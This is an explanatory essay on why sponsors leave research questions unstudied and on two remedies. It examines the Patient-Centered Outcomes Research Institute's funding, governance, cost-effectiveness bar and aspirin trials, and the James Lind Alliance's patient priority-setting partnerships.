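# Public funders and participatory priority-setting as remedies for neglected research

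## Why sponsors leave questions unstudied, and what a remedy must change

Undone science, a term from the sociology of science, is research that some group has identified as needed but that is unfunded, unfinished or ignored. Many of the standard cases concern drugs, food and industrial chemicals, where the companies that sell a product also pay for much of the research on it.

Governments, patients and scientists have tried two kinds of remedy. One is a public-interest funder, which pays for research on behalf of the people affected by the answer rather than those who sell what is being studied. The other is participatory priority-setting, in which patients or other affected people help decide which questions researchers study. Both ideas are now relevant to artificial intelligence, where the companies that build the most advanced systems also do much of the research on their risks.

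### What counts as undone science

In an early account of neglected research, *Science Studies and Activism*, Woodhouse, Hess and colleagues (2002) described socially relevant research that gets too little study, often because no group has "both money and interest" in it. Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues (2010), in *Undone Science*, tied the idea to social movements, defining undone science as research that civil society groups see as broadly beneficial but that remains unfunded, incomplete or ignored. They argue that because elites set the agendas of both public and private funders, and research is expensive, knowledge tends to follow the interests of people who already have influence. They insist that this is only a tendency, since funders differ, elites quarrel and some research needs no outside money. In a 2016 book that Raza quotes in *Science as Social Struggle*, David Hess, a co-author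 of both papers, called undone science "a structured absence" that grows out of inequality.

By this definition, undone science is a known unknown, a gap in research that somebody has already noticed. Other people may not think the gap is worth filling. Frickel and colleagues give the example of breast cancer, where a minority of campaigners want research on environmental causes, while most campaigners and the leading research networks support other work, notably genetics.

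So the label is a claim, and a claim can be wrong. Woodhouse and colleagues concede that nobody can prove what the correct balance of research would be. Some questions also go unfunded for good reasons:

- The work may be infeasible. Campaigners against chlorine chemistry argued that no government could systematically test the tens or perhaps hundreds of thousands of chlorinated substances, by-products and breakdown products. Frickel and colleagues call this "undoable science", and point out that asking for ever more such testing props up a system that cannot deliver it.
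- The answer may be worth little, because earlier studies have nearly settled the matter or because it is obvious. Nobody needs a randomised trial of parachutes.
- The knowledge, or the means of getting it, may do harm, as with the human experiments that the Nuremberg Code rules out.

The questions that remain after these exclusions go unstudied for two main reasons, which call for different remedies. Either those who could pay for the research would lose from the answer, or the people who need the answer have no say in what researchers study.

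### When the payer would lose by the answer

Suppose a firm sells a profitable drug and could run a head-to-head trial against a cheaper rival. The trial would cost $20m (all figures here are invented). The firm sees a 30% chance of a good result, which would bring in $50m of extra profit, and a 70% chance of a bad one, which would cost it $200m in lost sales. A bad result would save the drug's buyers the same $200m. Each column below assumes that the party named in its heading pays for the trial.

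| | Firm | All buyers together |
|---|---|---|
| Good result (30%) | 0.3 × $50m = +$15m | not counted |
| Bad result (70%) | 0.7 × −$200m = −$140m | 0.7 × $200m = +$140m |
| Cost of the trial | −$20m | −$20m |
| Expected value | −$145m | +$120m |

The firm does not run the trial, and it loses no money by leaving it undone. With these payoffs, the trial would make commercial sense only if the firm were more than 88% sure of a good result. The question can stay open even if no one has hidden or falsified anything.

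The table shows who will pay for the trial. Whether the trial is worth doing depends mostly on the health of patients who would otherwise take the worse drug, which the figures do not include. The $200m does not settle the question because it only moves from the firm to its buyers.

The trial is worth $120m to all buyers together, but they have no shared budget to pay for it. An insurer with a tenth of the market would spend $20m for an expected saving of $14m, while its competitors benefited for free. Only a buyer with more than a seventh of the market would come out ahead. Ellis (2007), in *Research on the Comparative Effectiveness of Medical Treatments*, a paper for the US Congressional Budget Office, makes this argument about comparative effectiveness research, which compares treatments already in use. Such knowledge is costly to produce and almost free to pass on, so whoever pays for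 it captures only part of the benefit. Economists call knowledge of this kind a public good. MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, takes the same view.

The Kauffman Foundation's *Incentivizing Comparative Effectiveness Research* offers a rival explanation. It accepts the public-good problem but argues that weak demand is a bigger obstacle, and it attributes that weak demand to the design of health insurance and the way insurers pay doctors. Ellis partly agrees. Insured patients pay only a small share of the cost of treatment, doctors who charge by the service have reason to prefer the expensive option, and Medicare, the public programme mainly for people over 65, had made only limited use of comparative evidence. If weak demand is the main problem, paying for more trials will produce answers that few people act on.

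Unlike the invented firm, real firms sometimes risk comparing their drug with a competitor's. Ellis describes a trial of two statins, which lower cholesterol, in which the sponsor's drug did worse than its competitor's on both cholesterol and deaths. The competitor had already funded a similar trial in which its drug also lowered cholesterol more, so avoiding the comparison probably no longer protected the sponsor's sales.

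More often companies choose a safer comparison. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared the sponsor's drug with a placebo, another of the company's own drugs or a different dose of the same drug. This is consistent with that calculation, but also with companies simply following the rules. Ellis notes that American regulators generally approve a drug without asking whether it beats the alternatives.

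The University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018) summarises a review by Alice Fabbri and colleagues of 36 studies on the subject. Nineteen of the studies found that industry favours topics it can turn into products. Food companies, for instance, tend to fund more work on single nutrients, which they can add to a product and advertise, than on whole diets. Seven other studies drew on internal documents from the tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining industries, which are better evidence of motive. The documents show companies building research agendas to support their policy positions and protect themselves from litigation. These industries may not be typical, since they are the ones whose papers outsiders managed to obtain.

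Sponsors can also avoid a question within a heavily studied field. Fabbri's group found that over 40% of the food-company-funded research they examined dealt with physical activity, while about 10% dealt with highly processed food. Anyone counting papers on obesity would have seen plenty of research despite this imbalance. The sample is limited, because only Coca-Cola and a Mars research centre disclosed enough to analyse.

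It is less clear whether industry money also skews universities' research agendas. Studies disagree, according to *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?*, and they are limited because they rely on case studies or on asking researchers, who may not notice what has influenced them.

### When the people who need the answer have no say

Some questions go unstudied even though studying them would threaten nobody's profits. Medical and pharmaceutical research long neglected rare diseases, for example, because the patients were too few and too scattered to get attention. *From invited to uninvited participation (and back?)* credits patient associations with forcing these diseases onto the research agenda.

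The two causes can also occur together. Frickel and colleagues describe people in Louisiana and California who live beside refineries and chemical plants and suspect that the fumes make them ill. Regulators there typically sampled the air for 24 hours every sixth day and compared the results with limits set for long-term averages. The residents worried about the spikes when a plant flared gas or had an accident, so they took their own samples over a few minutes with cheap devices called buckets. In Norco, Louisiana, their findings helped prompt Shell to start an extensive monitoring programme in 2002. But that programme also measured long-term averages, so the residents' question remained unanswered despite the new funding.

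Including patients in priority-setting does not guarantee a different research agenda. Sahra Gibbon interviewed supporters, staff and scientists at a large British breast cancer charity and found that very few of the women involved wanted to influence what it studied. Several thought it was not their place. Unless participation includes a way to turn what patients know into research questions, patients will tend to defer to the scientists.

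### Three decisions to take out of the sponsor's hands

A company that funds research on its own product normally also chooses the question, designs the study and decides how to publish the result. A remedy can transfer any of these roles to someone else without transferring the others. The James Lind Alliance priority-setting partnerships change who chooses the question but do not themselves fund the research, while the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute in the United States has its own money to spend.

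Control of design and publication matters even after someone agrees to study the right question. A sponsor can choose a weak comparison or report something other than what it set out to measure. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes discrepancies between the protocols and published reports of company-sponsored trials. Where industry still funds research, the usual protection is a firewall, a set of rules that stop funders from choosing, altering or suppressing the research.

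A public funder also has to decide how to find its questions. In investigator-led funding, researchers propose questions and the funder picks among the proposals, whereas in commissioned funding the funder chooses the question and invites researchers to answer it. This matters for undone science because an investigator-led funder can only support what somebody proposes. Joanna Kempner, another co-author of *Undone Science*, and her colleagues interviewed 41 researchers at prestigious American universities about work they considered off limits. Some had dropped lines of research after seeing what happened to colleagues who angered activists, and drug and alcohol researchers described a reluctance to study harm reduction or controlled drinking. The interviews show the range of such pressures but not how common they are. If researchers avoid a subject, though, a grant programme that waits for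 applications won't receive any on it. Commissioning avoids this problem, but the choice of questions then depends on who sits on the commissioning panel.

Governments are not automatically neutral funders either. ESWI's *How governments influence public health research* presents a scoping review that starts from the concern that official involvement can pull research away from academic practice. *[T]he most precise and thorough understanding of the situation we are struggling to change* retells an older example from disability research. The disability activist Paul Hunt attacked two researchers, Miller and Gwynne, who had agreed the terms of their study with government funders. He argued that the state and disability service providers both had policies to defend, so experts who brought them inconvenient facts could expect no more work from them. Hunt was a partisan in the dispute, but the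 incentive he described is the same as in the invented drug trial, with the state and the service providers in place of the firm.

### Five tests

It is easy to set up an institution with the right mission and hard to tell whether it has changed anything. Five questions help:

1. Did it choose a question that sponsors had avoided?
2. Did it, or anyone else, fund the work?
3. Did researchers finish the study and publish it?
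4. Did doctors, regulators, insurers or patients use the answer?
5. Did the funder survive giving answers that powerful people disliked?

An institution can do well on the early tests and fail a later one. Ellis describes a trial, partly funded by the US Department of Veterans Affairs, that compared drugs alone with drugs plus a stent (a small mesh tube that holds an artery open) in patients with stable heart disease. Over five years the stents made no difference to survival or heart attacks. Such a finding does little good until it changes what doctors do, and Ellis argues that meaningful savings would require changes in what doctors earn or patients pay. Substantial changes of that kind in Medicare would almost certainly need legislation, and any large savings would probably take a decade or more. A funder controls very little of this, so the result on the fourth test depends as much on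 the health system as on the research.

Public agencies that evaluate medical care risk being cut or closed. The National Center for Health Care Technology opened in 1978, made about 75 recommendations on what Medicare should cover, and closed at the end of 1981 amid opposition from some provider and industry groups. In the 1990s the Agency for Health Care Policy and Research issued guidelines on back pain after researchers it sponsored found too little evidence for certain spinal operations. Back surgeons objected strongly, some politicians proposed abolishing the agency, and its appropriation fell from $162m to $125m in fiscal 1996. In 2002 the House of Representatives voted to end the agency's funding, but it ultimately received a small increase that year.

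Ellis notes that the Center also suffered from a new administration's priorities, and the agency from wider doubts about the value of its research. Even so, a funder that must ask for its budget every year has reason to avoid a fight. Earmarked funding, money that the law reserves for one purpose, makes a funder less vulnerable, but it also makes it harder for legislators to cut off one that is doing poor work.

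### Additionality

All five tests face the problem of additionality, which is how much research exists only because of the funder. A list of grants does not show this, because another body might have paid for the same study a year later, or the researchers might have set aside equally useful work to do it.

*Daschle Care*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes a larger government role in health care, objects that federal funding may even drive out private funding. It points to Kaiser Permanente, a health plan that does much comparative research of its own. Kaiser is a fair example but perhaps an unusual one. Ellis argues that an insurer's research also benefits rivals that share the same doctors, and a plan with its own doctors, such as Kaiser, keeps more of the benefit. Plans can also keep their findings confidential, in which case the research exists but fails the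 test of publication.

Measuring additionality means estimating what would have happened without the funding. Counting how many of a funder's rejected proposals went ahead on other money would tend to overstate the funder's effect, because those proposals are likely to be weaker and less able to attract money anywhere. Ellis found no data on what health plans, medical societies and other private bodies spent on comparing treatments, and without that baseline nobody could tell whether a new public programme had added to total spending or replaced some private spending.

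The case that a study would not have happened without public funding is strongest when the question had gone unanswered for years, the firms involved stood to lose from the answer, and no single buyer was large enough to gain from paying for the study.

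## The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute

The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI) is an American nonprofit that spends public money on comparative effectiveness research. Congress created it in 2010, as part of the Affordable Care Act, because doctors and patients often had to choose between treatments that nobody had compared. *Re-Evaluating the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute*, an assessment by the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, cites an Institute of Medicine estimate that more than half of all treatments lack clear evidence of effectiveness.

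The federal government already had an agency for this kind of work, the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), but it was vulnerable. Its back-pain guidelines had angered surgeons in the 1990s, before Congress renamed it in 1999. *How different is research done by the Patient-centered Outcomes Research Institute* (Luce and Simeone, 2019) counts 11 comparative studies that AHRQ funded with money from the 2009 economic stimulus, and reports that AHRQ no longer funds such research now that PCORI exists. Some of PCORI's work may therefore have replaced studies that AHRQ would have supported, although the stimulus money was a one-time source.

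### Money outside the yearly budget

PCORI's founding statute makes it a corporation that is "neither an agency nor establishment of the United States Government". Its money comes from the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Trust Fund, which it can draw on without a new appropriation from Congress each year. General tax revenue supplies part of the fund. Another part comes from a fee on health insurers and on employers that insure their own staff, set at a few dollars a year for each person covered. Congress first provided funding through fiscal 2019, and in December 2019 extended it through fiscal 2029.

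The fee deals with the free-rider problem that kept an insurer with a tenth of the market from paying for the hypothetical trial of a drug. If all insurers share the $20m cost in proportion to their size, that insurer pays $2m and expects to save $14m.

Congress also wrote some protections for the independence of research into the statute. PCORI may not accept gifts or donations, so a company cannot sponsor one of its studies. It must release findings within 90 days of receiving them, and its researchers may publish in journals. An earlier version of the text would have required PCORI to cut off, for at least five years, any institution whose publications strayed from the evidence produced under its contract. Congress removed that penalty through amendments in the same Act.

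### Who governs it

The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, appoints all but two of PCORI's governors. The president therefore has little direct say over the board, although the directors of AHRQ and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, hold the other two seats.

| Group | Seats |
|---|---|
| Patients and health care consumers | 3 |
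| Physicians, nurses, hospitals and other providers | 7 |
| Private payers, including insurers and employers | 3 to 5 |
| Makers of drugs, devices and diagnostics | 3 |
| Independent health service or quality-improvement researchers | 1 |
| Federal or state government | 2 |
| Directors of AHRQ and NIH | 2 |

Patients have as many seats on PCORI's board as manufacturers. Providers, payers and manufacturers together hold 13 of 21 seats on the smallest possible board and 15 of 23 on the largest. Many of the people who would lose income from an unfavorable finding therefore belong to groups that together hold a majority. The board must adopt PCORI's priorities and research agenda by majority vote and cannot delegate this to staff.

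One argument for this design is that surgeons and manufacturers who helped choose a question will find it harder to dismiss the answer as the work of hostile officials. The groups involved also have different interests, and an insurer, for example, may welcome a finding that costs a drug company money.

The main protection against self-interest is recusal. Board members must step aside if they or a close relative could gain directly from a study's findings, or receive more than $10,000 a year from companies whose products PCORI is studying. This rule is easier to apply to a single trial than to a vote on a broad agenda, where a member can favour one field over another without a particular product being involved. PCORI must also open its draft priorities and agenda to public comment for at least 45 days, which gives outsiders a chance to notice what is missing.

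### The bar on cost-effectiveness

Congress kept one kind of question away from PCORI. Health economists often measure the benefit of a treatment in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A year in full health counts as 1, death counts as 0, and a year in poorer health counts as something in between. To judge a treatment, they divide its extra cost by the extra QALYs it brings:

cost per QALY = (cost of A − cost of B) ÷ (QALYs with A − QALYs with B)

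If treatment A costs $30,000 more than B and adds half a QALY, A costs an extra $60,000 per QALY gained. A health system can then set a threshold and decline to pay for treatments above it. The clause in the Social Security Administration's *Limitations on Certain Uses of Comparative Clinical Effectiveness Research* forbids PCORI to develop or use a dollars-per-QALY threshold to establish which care is cost-effective or recommended. It also covers similar measures that discount the value of a life because of disability, and forbids Medicare to use such a threshold to decide what to cover or how much to pay.

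Disability advocates have a serious objection to the measure, which can assign less value to extending a disabled patient's life. Suppose a health system will pay up to $100,000 per QALY, and a drug would give each of two patients one more year of life. The system would pay up to $100,000 for a patient in full health, but only up to $60,000 for a patient whose disability the formula scores at 0.6. The National Council on Disability's *NCD letter to Congress recommending QALY ban in Build Back Better Act* (2021) cites the PCORI clause in support of a ban in later legislation.

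Drug companies oppose the measure too, saying that it puts a price on life, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *ACA limits Medicare's use of key value metric for drug prices* (2015), which relays reporting from the *Wall Street Journal*. They also have a commercial reason, since England and Norway use QALYs in pricing certain medicines. Both statements date from years after the Act passed, so they show who supports the rule but not who got it written.

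Neumann and Weinstein (2010) attacked the clause in *Legislating against Use of Cost-Effectiveness Information*, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* within seven months of the Act becoming law. The general case against barring cost-effectiveness information is that money is limited whether or not anyone weighs costs against benefits. If an insurer pays a great deal for a treatment that does little, other patients go without something, and nobody has checked whether they needed it more.

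PCORI applies the rule more widely than its wording seems to require. The clause concerns thresholds, so on a narrow reading a researcher could calculate a cost per QALY as long as nobody compared it with a cut-off. *Comparative Effectiveness Research* (2025), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that PCORI's policy is not to fund any cost-effectiveness analyses, and that PCORI attributes this to limits in the statute.

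Congress loosened the restriction a little in 2019. PCORI's studies must now consider economic effects as well as health, including patients' out-of-pocket costs, time off work and the future cost of care. Researchers can therefore collect most of the data needed for a cost-effectiveness analysis, but PCORI won't fund the analysis itself.

This matters most when one treatment is slightly better and far more expensive. When two treatments work equally well, anyone can look up which is cheaper. But a hypothetical blood thinner might prevent one extra stroke a year for every 200 patients and cost $5,000 more per patient, so each stroke avoided would cost 200 × $5,000 = $1m. PCORI could pay for the trial that measures the benefit, but somebody else would have to pay for research on whether the drug is worth the extra cost. In real cases, that research means projecting costs and health for years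 after the trial ends, which takes time and money. Manufacturers of expensive drugs have little reason to commission such work independently, so Congress left this question neglected in the same area where it had set out to correct the sponsors' choices.

Medicare is also limited in how it can use PCORI's findings. Officials may use them in coverage decisions only through a transparent process with public comment, and may not refuse coverage solely because of comparative research. PCORI may not attach treatment guidelines or recommendations on coverage or payment to its findings.

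### From application to study

PCORI expects an application to compare at least two options that patients or doctors actually face. Applicants also have to recruit patients and other partners to help plan and run the study, and they have to explain how they might get the results used.

Scientists, patients and other stakeholders, such as clinicians and insurers, then score the application. They judge the study's technical merit, its potential to improve care, whether it is centred on patients, and how well it involves them. Luce and Simeone note that neither NIH nor AHRQ scored applications on the last two criteria. The reviewers first score applications online, then meet as a panel to discuss them and score them again.

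*Unique Review Criteria and Patient and Stakeholder Reviewers* (2018) examines the scores of 1,312 applications from five funding rounds between November 2013 and August 2015. Scientists' ratings of technical merit before the discussion were the best predictor of the final scores from all three kinds of reviewer, including patients.

Patients still had some influence. Applications were more likely to be funded if patients, stakeholders or scientists had rated their potential to improve care highly. For patient-centredness, however, the scientists' ratings were the ones associated with funding. The study is observational, and good proposals tend to score well on everything, so it cannot show how many decisions would have been different without patients' participation.

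The three groups agreed more after the panel discussion than before it. Each group, including the scientists, changed its scores on at least half of the applications, so the greater agreement may not have come only from patients deferring to the experts, the way many of the women did in Gibbon's study of a breast cancer charity.

Successful applicants get a contract instead of a grant, which lets PCORI enforce deadlines and requirements more closely. They report every six months and must submit their final results to PCORI's own peer review as well as any journal's. GAO looked at six studies in detail, and researchers from five described the reporting as a burden. Researchers from three said it also helped, for example by making the final report clearer.

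Patients and other partners may have more influence once a study is funded. *Methods and impact of engagement in research, from theory to practice* (Forsythe, Heckert and colleagues, 2017) analysed 235 progress reports from PCORI investigators. The investigators said that partners had helped choose the outcomes in 75% of the projects, the treatments to compare in 69% and the topic or question in 61%. These figures probably overstate the partners' influence, because most of the paper's authors worked for PCORI and the investigators were reporting, under their own names, to the body that funded them.

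The partners were also not a cross-section of patients. Among those who answered a separate survey, 55% had a postgraduate education and 78% were white. Investigators had nominated them, and only about half of those invited replied. People with the time and confidence to join a research team may want different things from a study than other patients do.

GAO also found practical limits. Some partners dropped out because the work took more time than they expected, and researchers sometimes turned down their suggestions because the budget could not cover them. PCORI has not routinely paid for the treatments its studies compare, reasoning that insurers usually cover them, and some eligible patients refused to join because they could not afford the treatment. A 2021 pilot lets researchers ask for help with some of these costs, but PCORI concedes it may not be able to cover expensive drugs and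 devices. This makes it easier to study cheap treatments than the expensive ones where a wrong choice wastes the most money.

### Two trials of aspirin

Aspirin is one of the cheapest treatments available. Doctors have long given it to people with heart disease to prevent heart attacks and strokes, usually at 81 mg or 325 mg a day. A higher dose might prevent more clots but might also cause more bleeding, and for decades no large trial had settled which dose was better.

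No company had a reason to compare the two doses. The patents on aspirin expired long ago, many firms sell it, and the two doses cost almost the same. Unlike the firm in the invented trial, a seller of aspirin would gain or lose little from the answer, so it would not recover the cost of the trial. Insurers would save little on the drug itself, because patients mostly buy it over the counter. Yet if the share of patients who died or went to hospital differed by half a percentage point between the doses, that would be 5,000 people in every million.

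In 2015, PCORI awarded $18.2m for ADAPTABLE, a pragmatic trial, meaning one that takes place in ordinary care with few added procedures. Researchers randomly assigned 15,076 patients with heart disease to one of two doses of aspirin and followed them largely through PCORnet, a network of electronic health records that PCORI had paid to build. The award comes to about $1,200 per patient, excluding the cost of the network.

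The results appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021. Among patients assigned to 81 mg, 7.28% died or went to hospital with a heart attack or stroke, compared with 7.51% of those assigned to 325 mg. This gap of 0.23 percentage points is small enough to be due to chance. Major bleeding was about equally rare in the two groups.

The trial does not prove that the doses are equally good, because many patients switched doses: 41.6% of the high-dose group and 7.1% of the low-dose group. The researchers counted patients by the dose they were assigned, which keeps the comparison fair but makes any real difference between the doses look smaller. If all the switchers had changed on the first day, 58.4% of one group and 7.1% of the other would have been taking the high dose, and the trial would have shown only about half of any true difference. Many switched later, so the actual reduction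 was smaller.

The switching suggests that patients find the lower dose easier to stay on, but it also partly reflects habit. Most participants already took aspirin before the trial, and about 85% of those took 81 mg. So the result probably did more to confirm what most patients were doing than to change it, though it gave the minority on the higher dose a good reason to ask whether they need it.

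The second trial, PREVENT CLOT, compared aspirin with heparin, a blood thinner often injected in patients with fractures to prevent clots. Unlike in the first trial, a product's sellers had something to lose. PCORI spent $11.2m on the comparison. According to GAO, patients on aspirin had similar health outcomes and were more likely to take their medicine as prescribed. Even without a cost-effectiveness analysis, it is clear why a hospital might want to replace an injection with a cheap pill.

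### What the money bought

By December 2024 PCORI had funded 950 studies, and researchers had completed 584 of them. A study takes five years on average from start to dissemination, and some take seven. Mental and behavioural health received the most money, about $1.27bn across 271 studies. Many treatments in that field, such as talking therapies, have no manufacturer to pay for a trial.

PCORI was slow to concentrate on the research Congress created it to fund. The Center for American Progress reviewed its grants and found that only 37% of the money in the first four years went to comparative effectiveness research. Much of the rest paid for research methods, data networks, communication tools and aids to help patients make decisions. Between December 2013 and January 2016, the share going to comparative effectiveness research rose to 58%, which brought its overall share to 51% of almost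 $1.4bn.

PCORI replied that the true total was 71%. Most of the gap comes from different definitions. PCORI counted nearly everything except methods and infrastructure, while the Center put most studies of communication tools and decision aids in a separate category. A trial comparing two ways to explain surgery may help patients, but it does not show whether they should have the operation.

Some of the early spending on infrastructure also proved useful later. ADAPTABLE relied on PCORnet, so it is too harsh to count the data network purely as money diverted from comparisons. PCORI also rarely compared one drug with another, which is harder to excuse. By January 2016 such studies had received 4.4% of its money, or roughly $60m, while prescription drugs made up 16.7% of national health spending. PCORI funded no studies of medical devices in its first four years. Companies have the most to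 lose in these fields, and public funders in other countries have taken on drug-against-drug trials more directly.

The Center reports that some experts thought PCORI was reluctant to provoke powerful industries. Its figures fit that suspicion but don't prove it, because a new funder that waits for researchers to propose studies will also get the kinds of studies academics already know how to do. Of the 434 projects that Forsythe and colleagues counted up to June 2016, only 11 were "targeted" awards, in which PCORI names the topic in advance.

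PCORI then moved towards commissioned funding. By 2016 it had offered up to $30m for studies of new blood thinners, up to $50m for multiple sclerosis treatments and up to $22m for chronic low back pain, including spinal fusion surgery. PCORI was evidently willing to fund research on back surgery, even though the subject had nearly led to the abolition of AHRQ's predecessor.

The Center also compared PCORI's grants with the 25 topics that the Institute of Medicine had ranked as most urgent in 2009, and found that about 16% of the money had gone to them. PCORI replied that it had funded at least one study on 72% of those topics. Both figures can be right, since one small study is enough to count a topic as funded, even if it doesn't settle the topic.

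Luce and Simeone assess PCORI more favourably. They compared 157 PCORI projects on cancer and mental health with NIH projects in the same two fields and with AHRQ's 11 earlier comparative studies. All of PCORI's projects compared treatments or other options. Things that patients notice, such as survival, symptoms or the ability to function, made up 85% to 91% of the main outcomes sampled from PCORI's projects, compared with 54% at AHRQ and, at NIH, 28% in cancer and 9% in mental health.

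The comparison has serious weaknesses, most of which the authors acknowledge. They judged for themselves which outcomes matter to patients, and their search of NIH projects left out most of NIH's clinical trials of treatments. Luce had been PCORI's chief science officer, and Pfizer and PhRMA, the drug industry's trade association, funded the study. A difference in style is also little evidence that nobody else would have funded the research. The case for that is much stronger for a trial like ADAPTABLE, where the question had stayed open for decades, than for the portfolio as a whole.

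### Getting doctors to use the results

Congress gave PCORI the job of funding research and, in a U.S. Code provision, made AHRQ responsible for broadly disseminating the findings. To do this, AHRQ receives a share of the same trust fund that supports PCORI.

The arrangement has produced little. GAO found that between 2016 and March 2025, AHRQ disseminated 16 PCORI-funded studies through channels such as newsletters and social media. All 16 were systematic reviews, which pool existing studies, and AHRQ had carried them out itself. It helped clinics put the findings of only one into practice, a review of non-surgical treatments for urinary incontinence in women that had cost PCORI $267,750. The resulting project, which began in 2022, gives primary care practices toolkits and guides.

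AHRQ officials told GAO that the other studies PCORI had recommended were either impractical to implement or, as single studies, too weak a basis for changing care across the country. Waiting for a second study before changing medical practice is sensible, because single studies sometimes mislead, but it works badly for neglected questions. If no one else has an interest in testing two doses of aspirin, there may never be a second trial to pool with the first. A large trial such as ADAPTABLE can also be more reliable than a review of several small ones.

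PCORI has responded by funding work to put research findings into practice. It has supported more than 100 dissemination projects and 80 implementation projects since December 2016, and in fiscal 2024 it committed $73m, or 11% of its awards, to this work. One award paid for a group of health systems to apply the findings of a study on prescribing the right antibiotics for children with respiratory infections. Another paid for briefs, podcasts and social media posts about the fracture trial. But some researchers told GAO that the awards were too small or too few.

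None of this shows how much medical care has changed. PCORI generally met its targets on 20 performance measures between fiscal 2020 and 2024, but several of those measures count citations of its studies. Congress gave AHRQ its dissemination work in 2010, but the agency had never evaluated that work as a whole. GAO recommended that the health department complete such an evaluation, and the department neither agreed nor disagreed.

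The people meant to use the research were disappointed early on. *Comparative effectiveness research in the USA* reports five annual surveys of officials, insurers, employers, researchers and others, sponsored by the National Pharmaceutical Council, an industry-backed group. In 2012, 77% of respondents expected comparative research to bring at least a moderate improvement in decisions by 2014. In the 2015 survey, only 19% thought it had done so by 2014. The respondents changed from year to year, and the surveys ended before researchers had completed the first PCORI study, so they are better evidence of inflated hopes than of PCORI's eventual effect.

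### PCORI and AHRQ since 2025

PCORI has kept funding research under the second Trump administration, with new awards in April and August 2026. By contrast, in March 2025 the health department announced staff cuts and a plan to fold AHRQ into a new Office of Strategy. Becker's Hospital Review's *Ranked*, which uses federal personnel data, shows AHRQ's workforce falling from 298 in fiscal 2024 to 103 in December 2025, the steepest fall of any agency in the department.

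Congress still gave AHRQ $345m for fiscal 2026, but Allen's *Trump Has Quietly Throttled an Agency* (2026) reported in late July that the agency had spent less than $15m on research grants and had issued no new ones for over a year. That month AHRQ told researchers that it would not pay the next instalments of many existing grants. Within days, the Spokesman-Review's *HHS research agency ends funding for dozens of health studies* counted at least 67 such grants, and later counts reached at least 104. One researcher had received two years of a five-year award and had to lay off a colleague just as the team was preparing to study changes to Medicare.

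AHRQ told grantees that it wanted to concentrate on priorities such as patient safety, antibiotic resistance and autism, but it also stopped funding a randomised trial on antibiotic use in 40 hospitals. A department spokesperson said that AHRQ had not terminated the grants but had declined to continue them, as the law allows.

The Citizens' Council for Health Freedom, an advocacy group, wants the cuts to go further. Its *CCHF Thanks Trump for AHRQ Grant Cuts, Calls for Agency Shutdown* (2026) argues that AHRQ's treatment protocols and quality measures let the government direct how doctors practise, and asks Congress to repeal the law behind the agency. Largely the same complaint almost closed AHRQ in the 1990s. It applies less easily to PCORI, which may not issue guidelines.

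AHRQ had not recovered by the autumn. In October, *Reimagining the Future of Health Research After Sweeping Cuts* (Hanson and Gorenstein, 2026) described the agency's "decimation" and the deep concern it had caused among academics.

Earmarked money cannot fully explain the difference, because AHRQ also draws on the trust fund. GAO notes that key staff who oversaw AHRQ's trust-fund work left in August 2024 and March 2025, which delayed the planned evaluation. A reserved budget does not help much if the department can remove the people who would spend it. PCORI's staff work for a separate corporation, which the health secretary has no power to reorganise.

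PCORI may also have been a less tempting target because providers, insurers and manufacturers sit on its board and it avoids the question of whether expensive treatments are worth their price. Its survival so far is therefore weak evidence that a funder with the same legal protection could survive publishing findings that these groups strongly disliked. The wider political review of federal grants has reached many other funders, and PCORI's protection lasts only through fiscal 2029, when the money Congress set aside in 2019 runs out.

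AHRQ's decline already affects PCORI. In September 2024 AHRQ offered up to $375m over five years for a new service to help states and clinics put comparative research into practice. AHRQ now has about a third of its former staff and is poorly placed to run such a programme, so PCORI must rely mainly on its own awards to get results to doctors.

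## James Lind Alliance priority-setting partnerships

The James Lind Alliance, a British non-profit initiative that began in 2004, helps patients, carers and clinicians agree on the ten questions about a disease or type of care that they most want researchers to answer. Each exercise is called a priority-setting partnership (PSP), and more than 150 had published a list by 2024. PSPs involve patients earlier than PCORI's scoring of applications, which usually happens after a research team has settled on a question. The Alliance has no research budget, so others must decide whether to fund studies of these questions.

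### What researchers study and what patients want studied

The Alliance grew partly out of a study of arthritis. Tallon and colleagues (2000), in *Relation between agendas of the research community and the research consumer*, collected some 930 studies of treatments for osteoarthritis of the knee. Of these, 59% were about drugs, 26% about surgery and about 15% about everything else. The team then surveyed people who might use such research, and of the 67 who replied, 24 put knee replacement first and 14 chose education and advice.

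The mismatch is smaller than it looks, because knee replacement is surgery, which already accounted for a quarter of the studies. The main gap was between the many studies of drugs and the few on subjects such as education. The sample of 67 people was also small. Patients' use of treatments may be better evidence than their stated preferences. *Consumer involvement in research is essential*, a letter by Tallon, Chard and Dieppe published the same year (2000), reported that 112 people with bad knees were using a wider range of treatments than the research literature would suggest.

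Crowe, Fenton and colleagues (2015), in *Patients’, clinicians’ and the research communities’ priorities for treatment research*, looked for the same gap across many conditions. The first 14 partnerships, which finished between 2007 and 2013, dealt with conditions as different as asthma, schizophrenia and pressure ulcers, and their 149 priorities mentioned 126 treatments. The team compared these treatments with those in random samples of 803 commercial and 879 non-commercial trials, registered between 2003 and 2012 and recruiting in the UK.

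| Treatments mentioned | Partnership priorities | Non-commercial trials | Commercial trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs, vaccines and biologicals | 18% | 37% | 86% |
| Surgery, radiotherapy, devices and diagnostics | 23% | about 30% | 11% |
| Education, exercise, psychological and physical therapies, diet, social care, services and other | 59% | about 30% | 3% |

(The paper's counts and percentages disagree slightly for the two entries of "about 30%", though not by enough to matter.)

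The commercial trials largely fit the incentives in the invented drug trial, since a company can patent a drug but not a set of exercises. The 3% figure also implies that companies rarely tested a drug against a non-drug treatment, such as an antidepressant against a talking therapy.

Even the non-commercial trials mentioned drugs twice as often as the partnerships did, and profit does not explain that difference. Crowe and colleagues suggest that drug trials are easier to design and interpret, and that some questions never occur to researchers. After the asthma partnership, for instance, a funder paid for a randomised trial of breathing exercises. Stephen Holgate, who chaired a national group of respiratory researchers, said that without the partnership nobody would have known how much support the subject had.

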